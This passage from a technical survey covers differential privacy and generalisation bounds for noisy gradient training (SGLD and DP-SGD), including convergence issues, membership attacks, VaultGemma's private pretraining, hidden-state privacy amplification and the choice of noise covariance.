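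The theorem requires an exact sample from the posterior, or nearly one. If the output's distribution is within L1 distance δ of the posterior, the guarantee becomes (ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). Proving that SGLD gets this close is difficult. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (Heller and Fetaya, 2021) cites a bound for non-convex problems in which the number of steps grows like e^(32LR²), where L measures the smoothness of the log density and R is the radius of the non-convex region. Even for LR² = 1, this factor is about 80 trillion.

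Wang, Fienberg and Smola also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on convergence, by adding up the privacy loss of each step. As the step size shrinks, the noise needed for privacy falls faster than the noise in SGLD, so SGLD's own noise suffices once the steps are small enough. For 20 passes over 50,000 examples with batches of 100, gradients of length at most 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula allows a step size of about 0.00015 on the average loss. Their composition theorem is much looser than later accounting methods, which give ε of about 0.3 for the running example at a step size of 0.01.

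Heller and Fetaya show how privacy can fail between the early steps, when little information has leaked, and convergence. They fit a line through the origin to data that lie exactly on a line with an enormous slope. The neighbouring dataset has one point at half the usual distance from the origin, still on the same line. Both posteriors are centred very close to the true slope and are hard to tell apart, but SGLD starts near zero, far from that slope. The closer point contributes a smaller gradient, so the run that uses it falls slightly behind in every pass. With millions of examples the noise is tiny, and the lag becomes many times larger than the noise. The lag fades only once both runs approach the true slope.

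In their numerical example, with about 18 million data points, a posterior sample is (0.5, 0.001)-private. After 48 passes, SGLD is not (38, 0.001)-private, which means that some outcome is more than e^38 times as likely with one dataset as with the other, after allowing for δ = 0.001. They prove that this gap in privacy can be made arbitrarily large.

The example relies on unbounded gradients. Its true slope grows faster than n, far beyond what the prior makes plausible. Wang, Fienberg and Smola exclude this case by assuming a bound L on the gradients, so the result does not refute their per-step accounting. But it shows that running SGLD for a while is not enough to claim the privacy guarantee of the posterior.

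Heller and Fetaya also attacked a small convolutional network trained with SGLD on MNIST. They altered one image so that models trained without it misclassified it. They then trained 1,000 models, some with the image and some without, and used half of them to build a classifier that guessed whether a model had been trained on the image. The classifier succeeded often enough to show that SGLD training was not private. The attack failed when they clipped the gradients, but clipping lowered accuracy by 8%. A failed attack doesn't prove privacy, and with 500 test models this one could not have demonstrated an ε above 4.89. Heller and Fetaya do not count the clipped version as SGLD, since it is unclear whether it still converges to the posterior.

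### From privacy to generalisation

A private method is also stable, because replacing one record barely changes the distribution of the weights and so barely changes the expected loss on any example. Suppose a method is ε-private with δ = 0, and an event has probability p with one dataset and p′ with its neighbour. Then p ≤ e^ε p′, and applying the same rule to the opposite event gives 1 − p′ ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The difference p − p′ is largest when both hold with equality, where p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and p′ = 1/(e^ε + 1). For a loss between 0 and 1 this gives

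expected gap ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove the simpler bound e^ε − 1 + δ, which is already vacuous at ε = 0.7.

Gaussian noise gives a better result than its ε suggests. Bun and Steinke prove that a method with ρ-concentrated privacy reveals at most ρn nats about a sample of n independent records. Inserting this into the basic mutual-information bound gives

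expected gap ≤ √(ρ/2)

For the running example with ρ = 0.002, this is 0.032, the same as the full-gradient stability bound. The table compares the two bounds at equal ε. Here ε refers to replacing a record, and the last column uses the conversion from ρ with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Gap bound for any ε-private method with δ = 0 | Gap bound for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
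| 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.72 |

With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss exceeds ε only with probability δ and is usually far smaller, whereas a method with δ = 0 may reach ε in every run. An ε of 1 or below therefore guarantees a generalisation gap of at most ten percentage points if the noise is Gaussian, but a general method needs an ε of about 0.2. At ε = 8, neither bound is useful. Abadi and colleagues call a single-digit ε a modest privacy budget, so a model can meet an accepted privacy standard without a useful guarantee of generalisation.

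The preceding bounds limit the average generalisation gap. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) proved that privacy also makes a large gap unlikely in any single run. The paper studies analysts who reuse one dataset for many questions and choose each question after seeing earlier answers. If the answers are ordinary averages, the amount of data needed to keep them reliable grows in proportion to the number of questions. With noise added to the answers, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

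Bassily and colleagues simplified the proof and improved the result. With enough data, the gap of an (ε, εκ)-private method exceeds a constant multiple of ε with probability at most of order κ. Their proof uses about 1/κ copies of the method, run on separate samples, and a monitor that selects the copy with the largest gap. The monitor only processes private outputs, so the whole procedure is still private. If a single copy had a large gap with probability much greater than κ, the monitor would usually find one, but a bound on the average gap for such procedures rules this out. The monitor exists only in the proof, so it can use the true distribution of the data.

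Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, point out that bounds from (ε, δ) alone do not depend on the data distribution, so a small bound also rules out memorising random labels. With random labels in ten classes, the expected accuracy on new data is 10%, so if the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.10, the average training accuracy is at most 20%, however large the network is.

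### A large model trained with DP

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is an open-weight language model with one billion parameters. Its developers used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, on the same 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model of its size trained from scratch with DP.

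The run took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. By the formula above, the noise in one step is only about 4% as long as the longest possible averaged gradient, even though the model has a billion weights. Private training needs such large batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. The developers shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make batches of this size feasible.

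The guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one sequence, not to one person. The data mixture can contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For a document that fits into one sequence, the protection could therefore weaken to ε = 14, with a larger δ. Protection is even weaker for someone whose details appear in many different documents.

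The cost in accuracy is considerable. The developers compare the model with Gemma 3 1B, which they trained without DP, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

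VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe. The largest loss is in factual recall, which depends on details that few documents contain. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in text that the models wrote themselves. On a measure of factual accuracy, VaultGemma scored 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

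To test for memorisation, the developers took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

For an arbitrary method, ε = 2 would allow a generalisation gap of up to 0.76, but the settings of this run imply a much smaller one. The training data fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. The noise multiplier is too small for the approximation q²/(2m²), but the calculation with e^(1/m²) gives a total KL divergence below 0.005 when one sequence is replaced. That would limit the expected gap to 0.05 for a loss between 0 and 1. The reported ε is much larger because it also has to cover very unlikely outcomes. Unlike the privacy guarantee, the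 generalisation bound assumes that sequences are independent, and repeated or split documents violate this assumption.

### Why generalisation does not imply privacy

A training method can generalise perfectly and still reveal someone's record. Suppose we change any private training method so that it also copies one person's card number into a few weights that the network never uses. The losses, generalisation gap and uniform stability stay the same, but anyone who reads those weights learns the number. Uniform stability limits only changes in the loss, and *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) notes that it can be lost when the output is processed further. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the whole distribution of the weights, and no later processing can weaken that guarantee.

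Information bounds do take the whole distribution into account, but they limit only the total information revealed about all records, however it is divided among them. As calculated earlier, a model trained on 50,000 examples can reveal 250 nats about them and still have a generalisation gap of at most five percentage points. The 250 nats are about 45 bytes, enough for one person's name and card number.

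An algorithm can generalise without randomness and still fail to be differentially private. The mean of 50,000 numbers between 0 and 1 is a stable estimate because replacing one number changes it by at most 0.00002. But someone who knows the exact mean and 49,999 of the numbers can calculate the remaining one, so publishing the mean does not satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε and δ below 1.

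## Do the guarantees weaken as training continues?

Most of the bounds so far add a term for each training step, so they grow with the length of the run. In the running example with full gradients (β = n = 50,000 and gradients of length at most 1), the stability bound on the generalisation gap is 0.032 at a total step size of 100, rises to 0.32 at 10,000 and becomes vacuous at 100,000. The privacy loss ρ grows from 0.002 to 2 as the total step size goes from 100 to 100,000.

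Langevin diffusion converges to the Gibbs posterior, which does not depend on training time. Once a run has converged, further training cannot make its weights depend more strongly on the data, so the bounds on generalisation error and privacy loss should stay below a fixed limit however long training continues. Harel and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound has such a limit without requiring the run to converge, but the bound is nearly the same for true and random labels. The other known limits come from arguments in which noise gradually erases the effect of early steps, and their size depends on how quickly it does so.

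### Comparing a run with its limit

Raginsky and colleagues bounded the generalisation gap of SGLD by comparing the run with the Gibbs posterior. Their bound adds the Gibbs posterior's own gap, which is of order 1/n, to the distance between the continuous diffusion and the Gibbs posterior, which shrinks exponentially with time, and the distance between SGLD and the diffusion, which comes from finite steps and random minibatches. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) point out in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* that this last error grows with the total step size. The bound therefore weakens over a long run unless the steps are very small.

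The exponential rate depends on the spectral gap, which measures how fast the diffusion's distribution stops depending on its starting point. This can be extremely slow on a surface with several valleys. If the ridge between two valleys rises h above the valley floor, the Gibbs density on the ridge is e^(−βh) times the density on the floor, and the time to cross grows roughly like e^(βh). With β = 50,000 and a ridge of only 0.001, e^(βh) is about 5 × 10²¹. Farghly and Rebeschini note that the training time such analyses require can grow exponentially with both β and the number of weights.

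### Two runs that drift back together

Farghly and Rebeschini compare two runs on neighbouring samples and show that the noise keeps pulling their distributions together. Their analysis does not require the runs to have converged to the Gibbs posterior. They measure the difference between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between paired draws over all ways of pairing them.

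Suppose two runs train on datasets of n examples that differ in one replaced example, no example's gradient is longer than L, and training uses weight decay with coefficient κ. A batch of b examples contains the replaced one with probability b/n, in which case a step of size η can increase the distance between the runs by at most 2Lη. Otherwise both runs compute gradients from the same examples, and the proof pairs their noise so that each random move in one run is the mirror image of the move in the other. Each run still has ordinary Gaussian noise, but the distance between them follows a random walk. When the distance reaches zero, the runs merge and stay together until a batch contains the replaced example. Weight decay keeps them from drifting apart indefinitely before they meet.

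On average, these steps shrink a suitably adjusted distance by a factor e^(−η/C), for some constant C. The distance stops growing when the average increase from the replaced example equals the average shrinkage, which happens at about

2LC × b/(n − b)

Converting this back to ordinary distance multiplies it by at most 2K, where K is another constant, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. So however long training lasts, the generalisation gap for the continuous version of SGLD stays below about 4L²KC × b/(n − b), which shrinks like 1/n.

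The constants are the problem. If κ is less than the smoothness s of the loss, then

K = exp(2βL²(s − κ)/κ²)

and C contains the same factor. For L = s = 1 and the weight decay of 0.02 in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, the exponent is 245 million at β = 50,000 and still 4,900 at β = 1. The exponential disappears when κ is at least s, but such strong weight decay makes the whole training objective convex.

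Actual SGLD also has a discretisation error at every step. The contraction again helps by shrinking old errors as each step adds a new one, so the total does not grow with time, whereas it does in the bound of Raginsky and colleagues. The total is still proportional to √(ηd), where d is the number of weights. To keep the rate of 1/n, Farghly and Rebeschini choose η of order 1/(n²d). With n = 50,000 and 1.6 million weights, η is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and reaching a total step size of 100 would take 4 × 10¹⁷ steps.

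They also prove a version without the limit L on gradient lengths. It requires the loss to be dissipative, which means that for some positive constants a and c,

⟨∇ℓ(w, z), w⟩ ≥ a‖w‖² − c

Far from the origin, the gradient then always pushes the weights back, and more strongly the farther away they are. Near the origin the surface can have any smooth shape, but every local minimum must lie within √(c/a) of the origin. Under this assumption, the bound shrinks as 1/√n when η is proportional to 1/n, with constants that are in general exponential in d. For a fixed sample size, the bound grows without limit as η goes to zero, because the distance used in the proof grows by about √η in a step with the replaced example but contracts only in proportion to η.

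With full gradients, every step uses the replaced example, so the proof has no steps in which it can contract the distance, and the bound again increases forever. This must be a weakness of the proof method, since replacing one example changes a full gradient less than it changes a minibatch gradient.

### Tracking the divergence between two samples

Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, replace distance with KL divergence, which removes the problem with small steps. They use the fact that the mutual information between weights and data is at most the average divergence between runs on two independent samples S and S′. For continuous Langevin dynamics, let J be the average squared difference between the gradients of the two log densities. Then

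rate of change of D ≤ (β/2) × (average squared difference between the gradients on S and S′) − J/(2β)

The gradient difference pushes the two distributions apart, while the noise smooths them out. Under a log-Sobolev inequality, the noise reduces the divergence at a rate at least proportional to its current size, which gives exponential decay. For smooth, dissipative losses and any fixed step size below a threshold, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is of order 1/√n throughout training. Earlier information bounds sum over the whole trajectory without including this decay.

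The general theorem includes an additional constant that has nothing to do with the difference between the samples. Futami and Fujisawa can remove it for strongly convex losses, and for losses of size at most M with weight decay κ. In the second case, the decay rate is

κ/(4e^(8βM))

With κ = 0.02, M = 1 and β = 1, old gradient differences take a total step size of about 600,000 to lose their influence. At β = 10, they take about 10³⁷. An ordinary training run ends long before the decay has any effect, so in practice the bound behaves like a sum over steps.

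Information bounds usually assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian, which is unproven for the unbounded losses that networks minimise in training. Futami and Fujisawa also show that, under smoothness and dissipativity, the weights have roughly Gaussian tails and the loss grows at most like the square of the weights' norm. The loss therefore has tails no heavier than a squared Gaussian's, which is enough for a similar bound on the training loss itself.

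### Decay towards a prior

The decay in Mou and colleagues' PAC-Bayes bound has no factor exponential in β, because their Gaussian prior has a single peak and no barriers to cross. But the bound grows with the whole gradient of the training loss, including the part that would be common to both samples in Futami and Fujisawa's analysis.

*Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to any method whose next weights depend only on the current weights, the data and fresh randomness. The older proofs use a differential equation for the density of the weights, which exists only for certain kinds of noise. Dupuis and colleagues instead let training steps occur at random times, at an average rate of one per unit of time. The density then changes smoothly even though each step is a jump, and they derive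 an exact formula for how fast the divergence from the prior changes. The rate equals a term measuring how far a training step departs from a step of a reference process without data, minus a term measuring how strongly that reference process contracts towards the prior.

For SGLD with weight decay, the reference process takes the same steps without the gradient. If training starts from the matching Gaussian prior and the minibatch gradients keep a typical length G, the divergence levels off at about

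βG²/(2κ)

For β = 50,000, κ = 0.02 and G = 0.1, this is 12,500 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.50. At G = 1 the bound is vacuous. These values are similar to those from Mou and colleagues' bound. The influence of old gradients fades over a total step size of about 1/κ = 50, or 5,000 steps.

The guarantee applies to a run with a random number of steps. At time 10,000, this number has a standard deviation of 100, so the bound limits the gap averaged over a range of stopping points rather than the gap after exactly 10,000 steps. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the difference between the two vanishes exponentially fast if training converges exponentially fast to some distribution. Applying this result to a non-convex run therefore depends on how quickly the run converges.

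The same formula gives what they believe is the first generalisation bound for gradient descent that evaluates each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. For strongly convex losses, earlier steps again lose their influence, and the bound depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on gradient lengths.

### Privacy when only the final weights are public

Composition adds up the privacy loss of every step. A hidden-state analysis can give a tighter privacy bound because noise from later steps also helps conceal what happened in earlier ones. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues showed this in 2018 for smooth convex losses and called the effect privacy amplification by iteration.

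Altschuler and Talwar describe the argument in terms of a shifted divergence, the smallest Rényi divergence reachable after moving the draws from one distribution by at most a distance z. Small gradient steps on a smooth convex loss never push two points apart, so a shift cannot grow when both runs use the same gradient. Gaussian noise of variance σ² can remove a shift of length a, which adds ρ = a²/(2σ²) to the privacy loss.

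Because this cost is quadratic, it is cheaper to remove a shift in small pieces. If one record shifts the weights by a, and R noisy steps are available, each step can remove a/R. The total cost is

R × (a/R)²/(2σ²) = a²/(2σ²R)

In the running example with batches of 100, replacing a record in a batch can shift the weights by 0.0002, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.00063. Removing the shift in one step gives a privacy loss of ρ = 0.05. If the record appears in the first of the 500 batches in a pass, removing the shift gradually over the pass reduces the loss to 0.0001. For a record in the last batch, the loss is still 0.05.

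This argument covers a single pass. Over many passes the costs still add up, and Chourasia, Ye and Shokri found the first ceiling in 2021, for full gradients and smooth, strongly convex losses. Their method resembles that of Futami and Fujisawa: each step creates some new divergence between neighbouring runs, and the dynamics shrink the old divergence at a steady rate. With curvature of at least μ in every direction, the bound that Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, attribute to them becomes

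ρ ≤ (4βL²/(μn²)) × (1 − e^(−μτ/2))

where τ is the total step size. For μ = 0.02 in the running example, ρ can never exceed 0.004, while composition passes this value at τ = 200. Inserting the ceiling into the generalisation bound √(ρ/2) limits the gap to 0.045 at all times.

A direct extension to minibatches replaces n² with b². With batches of 100, the ceiling is ρ = 1,000, which is too high to be useful. The extension treats each step that uses the record as a step on a tiny dataset and ignores the other steps. Ye and Shokri account for those other steps, in which both runs use the same examples and the noise reduces the divergence between the runs. For fixed batches in a fixed order, their formula gives a ceiling of about 0.002 for a record in the first batch and 0.05 for one in the last. Composition over the same batches reaches ρ = 1 after 20 passes.

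With random batches, the distribution of the final weights is a mixture over all possible batch sequences, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of passes. Ye and Shokri therefore bound the divergence between the mixtures one pass at a time. They also note that composition is still adequate for runs that converge within a few passes.

### A ceiling for convex losses

Strong convexity makes every gradient step pull the two runs together. If the loss is merely convex, a step may leave their distance unchanged, so it was unclear whether any ceiling existed. Altschuler and Talwar proved that one does, provided that training projects the weights back into a convex region of finite diameter B after each step. For T steps and a wide range of settings, the privacy loss is at most a constant factor times

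(βηL²/n²) × min(T, Bn/(Lη))

Their proof looks only at the last R steps. Whatever happened before, the two runs are at most B apart when these steps begin. Part of the noise then hides the initial distance, in R small pieces, and the rest hides the difference between the gradients. A larger R makes the first task cheaper and the second more expensive. For full gradients and an equal split of the noise, the total is

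ρ ≤ βB²/(2ηR) + 2βηL²R/n²

This is smallest at R = Bn/(2Lη), where it equals 2βLB/n. The number of steps T has disappeared.

For n = 50,000, η = 0.01 and L = B = 1, the burn-in Bn/(Lη) is 5 million steps, or 20,000 passes over the data with batches of 200. A run of ordinary length therefore gets no benefit from the ceiling. The ceiling is also high at β = n, where ρ = 2, or ε = 11.6 at δ = 0.00001. Lowering it to ρ = 0.1, or ε = 2.2 at the same δ, would require β = 2,500.

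Altschuler and Talwar show that the long burn-in is real with a one-dimensional example in which every record but one has zero loss, and the remaining record always pushes the weight to the right. The run is a random walk that drifts slightly if that record is included and has no drift otherwise. The average drift is ηL/n per step, so it takes about Bn/(Lη) steps to carry the weight across the region. Until then, every further step makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

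If the loss is strongly convex, the region no longer needs to be bounded, and the burn-in shrinks to about 1/(ημ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For μ = 0.02, this is 5,000 steps. If the step size decreases, with η proportional to t^(−c) for some c between 0 and 1, the bound on ρ keeps growing after the burn-in, but only like T^c.

*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) extends the analysis to weakly smooth convex losses, whose gradients may change more abruptly than ordinary smoothness allows.

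### The dispute over non-convex losses

Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity appeared essential for a ceiling on privacy loss, because their argument needs steps that never move two points further apart, and steps near a ridge between two valleys can do that. Two papers from 2024 seem to disagree about whether convexity is necessary.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs a non-convex loss for which hiding the intermediate weights gives no protection. The model has a single weight. Its higher digits store a running total of the evidence about whether a certain record is in the dataset, and its lower digits contain the latest noisy update. At each step, the gradient function rounds the weight to separate the two parts. It calculates how much the latest update favours the dataset with the record over the one without it, adds the result to the total and clears the lower digits.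 Each example contributes only a tiny part of this change, so gradient clipping does not interfere. The final weight therefore contains approximately the same evidence as the full sequence of weights.

Annamalai tested this by running DP-SGD 5,000 times on a dataset of 10 billion zeros and 5,000 times on the same dataset with one additional record. An attacker who saw only the final weight had almost exactly the error rates that composition predicts for an attacker who sees every step. The measured ε matched the theoretical ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

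Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, nevertheless prove a ceiling for non-convex losses on a bounded region. They need the gradients to be Hölder continuous, which means that for some constant H and some power p between 0 and 1 (p = 1 is ordinary smoothness),

‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(w′, z)‖ ≤ H‖w − w′‖^p

The results are compatible because Annamalai's loss violates Chien and Li's condition. Rounding makes the gradient of this loss jump, so two almost equal weights can move far apart in one step, and later noise cannot hide the resulting difference. Smoothing out the jumps could satisfy the condition, but only with a very large constant H, which makes the theorem's bound on privacy loss very high.

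Even for well-behaved non-convex losses, the ceiling is far above the convex one. Because a gradient step can stretch distances by a factor of 1 + ηs, any shift that the noise has not yet removed may grow by 1% per step for η = 0.01 and s = 1. Spreading the removal over millions of steps therefore no longer helps, and the saving is equivalent to spreading it over about 50. For small steps, Chien and Li's formula for full gradients then gives a ceiling of roughly

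ρ = βsB²/2

Unlike the ceiling for convex losses, this does not shrink as the dataset grows. The table shows ρ in the running example with full gradients, B = s = 1 and, in the strongly convex case, μ = 0.02. Each entry is the smaller of the ceiling and the sum over steps.

| Steps | Sum over steps | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
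| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 20 | 0.004 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 2,000 | 0.004 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 trillion | 200,000 | 0.004 | 2 | 25,000 |

In the non-convex case, ρ stops growing only after about 125 billion steps, long after it has become too large to give a useful guarantee. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also finds a ceiling proportional to B² for smooth non-convex losses, and concludes that privacy bounds are inherently looser without convexity. Its formula relies on the noise of a single step to mask the whole diameter, so the ceiling is about 1.3 million for the settings in the table.

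*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) later applied hidden-state analysis to methods that estimate gradients from loss values alone. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) considers the related case of noise in the objective.

The question is still open for ordinary neural networks. Many use activation functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their gradients can therefore jump, so Chien and Li's theorem does not cover them, but nobody expects their losses to store evidence as Annamalai's does. In most attacks on such networks with random batches, the final weights leaked less than the composition bound allows, but two studies that Annamalai cites found leakage close to the theoretical limit without random batches. Any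 general improvement for networks would therefore have to depend on how training selects its batches, or on some as yet unidentified property of natural losses.

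## Which noise covariance, step size and temperature give the best guarantee?

Stronger noise improves almost every bound so far. With infinitely strong noise, the weights would not depend on the data, so the generalisation gap would be zero and privacy would be perfect, but the model would have learned nothing. A fair comparison between two kinds of noise therefore requires scaling them so that they harm training equally.

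### Measuring the harm to training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Information-theoretical Generalization Bounds via Anisotropic Noise in SGLD*, argue that the trace of the noise covariance Σ is the right measure of how much the noise harms the training loss. The trace is the sum of the noise variances over all directions, or equivalently the average squared length of the noise. Noise is as likely to push the weights uphill as downhill, so its first-order effect on the training loss averages to zero. If the training loss has smoothness s, the remaining average effect of one step's noise is at most (s/2) × tr(Σ).

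This limit treats every direction as if it had the greatest possible curvature. To second order, the increase is ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so noise in flat directions should add almost nothing to it. On a small image classifier, Wang and colleagues found that isotropic noise and noise shaped like the gradient covariance gave almost the same training curve when their traces were equal, but clearly different curves when tr(HΣ) was matched instead.

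A short calculation suggests why the trace works better over many steps. Near a minimum with curvature h in some direction, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance v. For small ηh, the variance of the displacement settles at about v/(2ηh). The excess loss is h/2 times this variance, or v/(4η). The curvature cancels because noise raises the loss more in a steep direction, but the gradient steps also remove it faster. Summed over all directions, the excess loss is tr(Σ)/(4η).

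*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) tests this case numerically, using ten directions with curvatures from 1 to 100. Isotropic and anisotropic noise of equal trace led to nearly the same excess loss once training settled, within 1% of the predicted values. In a real network, many directions are too flat for the parameters to settle along them during training. Once the step sizes sum to τ, noise in directions with curvature far below 1/τ has added little to the loss.

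### The best shape for generalisation

With covariance Σ, the KL cost of a noisy step becomes

D = (η²/2) × ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is again the difference between two gradients at the same weights. A difference costs more if it points in a direction with little noise. Suppose Δ is the deviation of one example's gradient from the mean gradient. Averaged over examples, the cost is then proportional to tr(Σ⁻¹C), where C is the gradient covariance.

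Let a(i) be the variance of the gradients along the i-th eigenvector of C, and let v(i) be the variance of the noise in that direction. We want to minimise the sum of a(i)/v(i) while the v(i) add up to a fixed trace c. Increasing v(i) lowers the sum at the rate a(i)/v(i)². At the best allocation this rate is the same in every direction, since otherwise moving some noise from one direction to another would lower the sum. So v(i) must be proportional to √a(i), and the best covariance is proportional to the matrix square root of C.

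The full proof is harder because the noise in one step changes where the run goes, and so changes every later gradient. Wang and colleagues handle this by swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, so that the average is over paths of the reference run that serves as the prior. They then choose the prior greedily, one step at a time. The square root is therefore optimal for this bound and choice of prior, but noise of another shape could still give a smaller true gap.

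They conclude that the optimal noise is quite close to the gradient covariance, and hence to the noise that SGD gets from its minibatches. One can test this remark with two directions in which the gradient variances are 100 and 1. Wang and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it uses only their criterion:

| Noise covariance | Noise variance in each direction | tr(Σ⁻¹C) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √C | 10c/11 and c/11 | 121/c |
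| Isotropic | c/2 and c/2 | 202/c |
| Proportional to C | 100c/101 and c/101 | 202/c |

The last two rows tie for every possible C, because both choices give d × tr(C)/c in d dimensions. So by this criterion, noise shaped like SGD's own is no better than isotropic noise. It has the same eigenvectors as the optimum and puts more noise where gradients vary more, but it varies too much between directions and leaves too little noise where gradients vary least.

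The prior's noise must have the same shape as the training noise, because a mismatch itself loosens the guarantee. If the prior has isotropic noise, as in the bound of Negrea and colleagues, halving the training noise variance in one direction adds about 0.15 nats per step. Over 11,330 directions, that is 1,700 nats per step. Wang and colleagues also find the optimal training noise for an isotropic prior. It still follows the order of the gradient variances but is more even than C. In their main theorem, the covariance may depend on the current weights but not on the training sample, so that the prior can use the same covariance.

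### A test on images of clothing

Wang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 11,330 weights on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They used full gradients and a step size of 0.07. Throughout training, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was about 10⁷ times the 500th largest. For a sample of isotropic Gaussian noise, the ratio would be about 1.1.

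Taking the square root reduces a ratio of 10⁷ to about 3,200, so the optimal noise is still very uneven, though far less so than SGD's. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, at the rate this ratio implies, tr(Σ⁻¹C) is about 1,000 times smaller with square-root noise than with isotropic noise, which makes the bound on the gap about 30 times smaller.

At equal trace, square-root noise gave a smaller gap between test and training loss than isotropic noise, with nearly identical training curves. The gap was also smaller than with noise proportional to the gradient covariance, consistent with the table. Square-root noise came closer than isotropic noise to the gap of ordinary SGD.

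However, the theorem does not cover the runs in this experiment. To save computation, Wang and colleagues estimated the covariance from the training data every ten passes and kept only its 100 largest eigenvalues. They added no noise in the other 11,230 directions, so any gradient difference in those directions makes the KL term infinite. Harel and colleagues cite the same problem as an obstacle to extending their own bound to SGD-like noise, which may be confined to a few directions.

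The gap may also be smaller because square-root noise drives the weights out of sharp valleys and lets them settle in flatter ones, whatever its effect on the KL divergence. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes SGD's own noise as having this effect because it is strongest in the directions of high curvature. The review adds that SGD's noise often has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which Gaussian noise cannot reproduce with any covariance. Shaped covariances also appear in proofs that use noise only in the analysis and not in training, as in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026).

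### Why privacy limits the shape

A generalisation bound can average over examples, but a privacy guarantee must protect even a person whose gradient points in the direction with the least noise. If clipping allows gradients of length 1 in every direction, the privacy loss ρ is proportional to 1/v, where v is the smallest noise variance in any direction. In the example with two directions, 1/v is 2/c for isotropic noise, 11/c for square-root noise and 101/c for noise proportional to C. At a fixed trace, isotropic noise therefore gives the best privacy guarantee under this kind of clipping.

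Shaped noise becomes useful if the clipping has a matching shape. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an estimate of the mean from each gradient, multiplies the result by a matrix M, and clips the product to length 1. It then adds isotropic noise and undoes the multiplication and the subtraction. The privacy calculation is the same as for DP-SGD, because it depends only on the clipped vector and the isotropic noise. In the original coordinates, the noise has covariance proportional to (MᵀM)⁻¹.

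A larger M makes the final noise weaker but clips more gradients. The average squared length of the transformed gradients, tr(MᵀMC), is an upper bound on the fraction that exceed length 1. Gilani and colleagues fix this quantity at a chosen value γ and minimise the trace of the noise covariance. Wang and colleagues solved the same problem with the objective and constraint swapped, and the optimal noise covariance is again proportional to √C. For gradient variances of 100 and 1, the trace is proportional to 121/γ, compared with 202/γ for isotropic noise.

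It is also 202/γ for whitening, a common transformation that gives the gradients equal variance in all directions. Gilani and colleagues prove that their choice beats whitening unless the variances were already equal.

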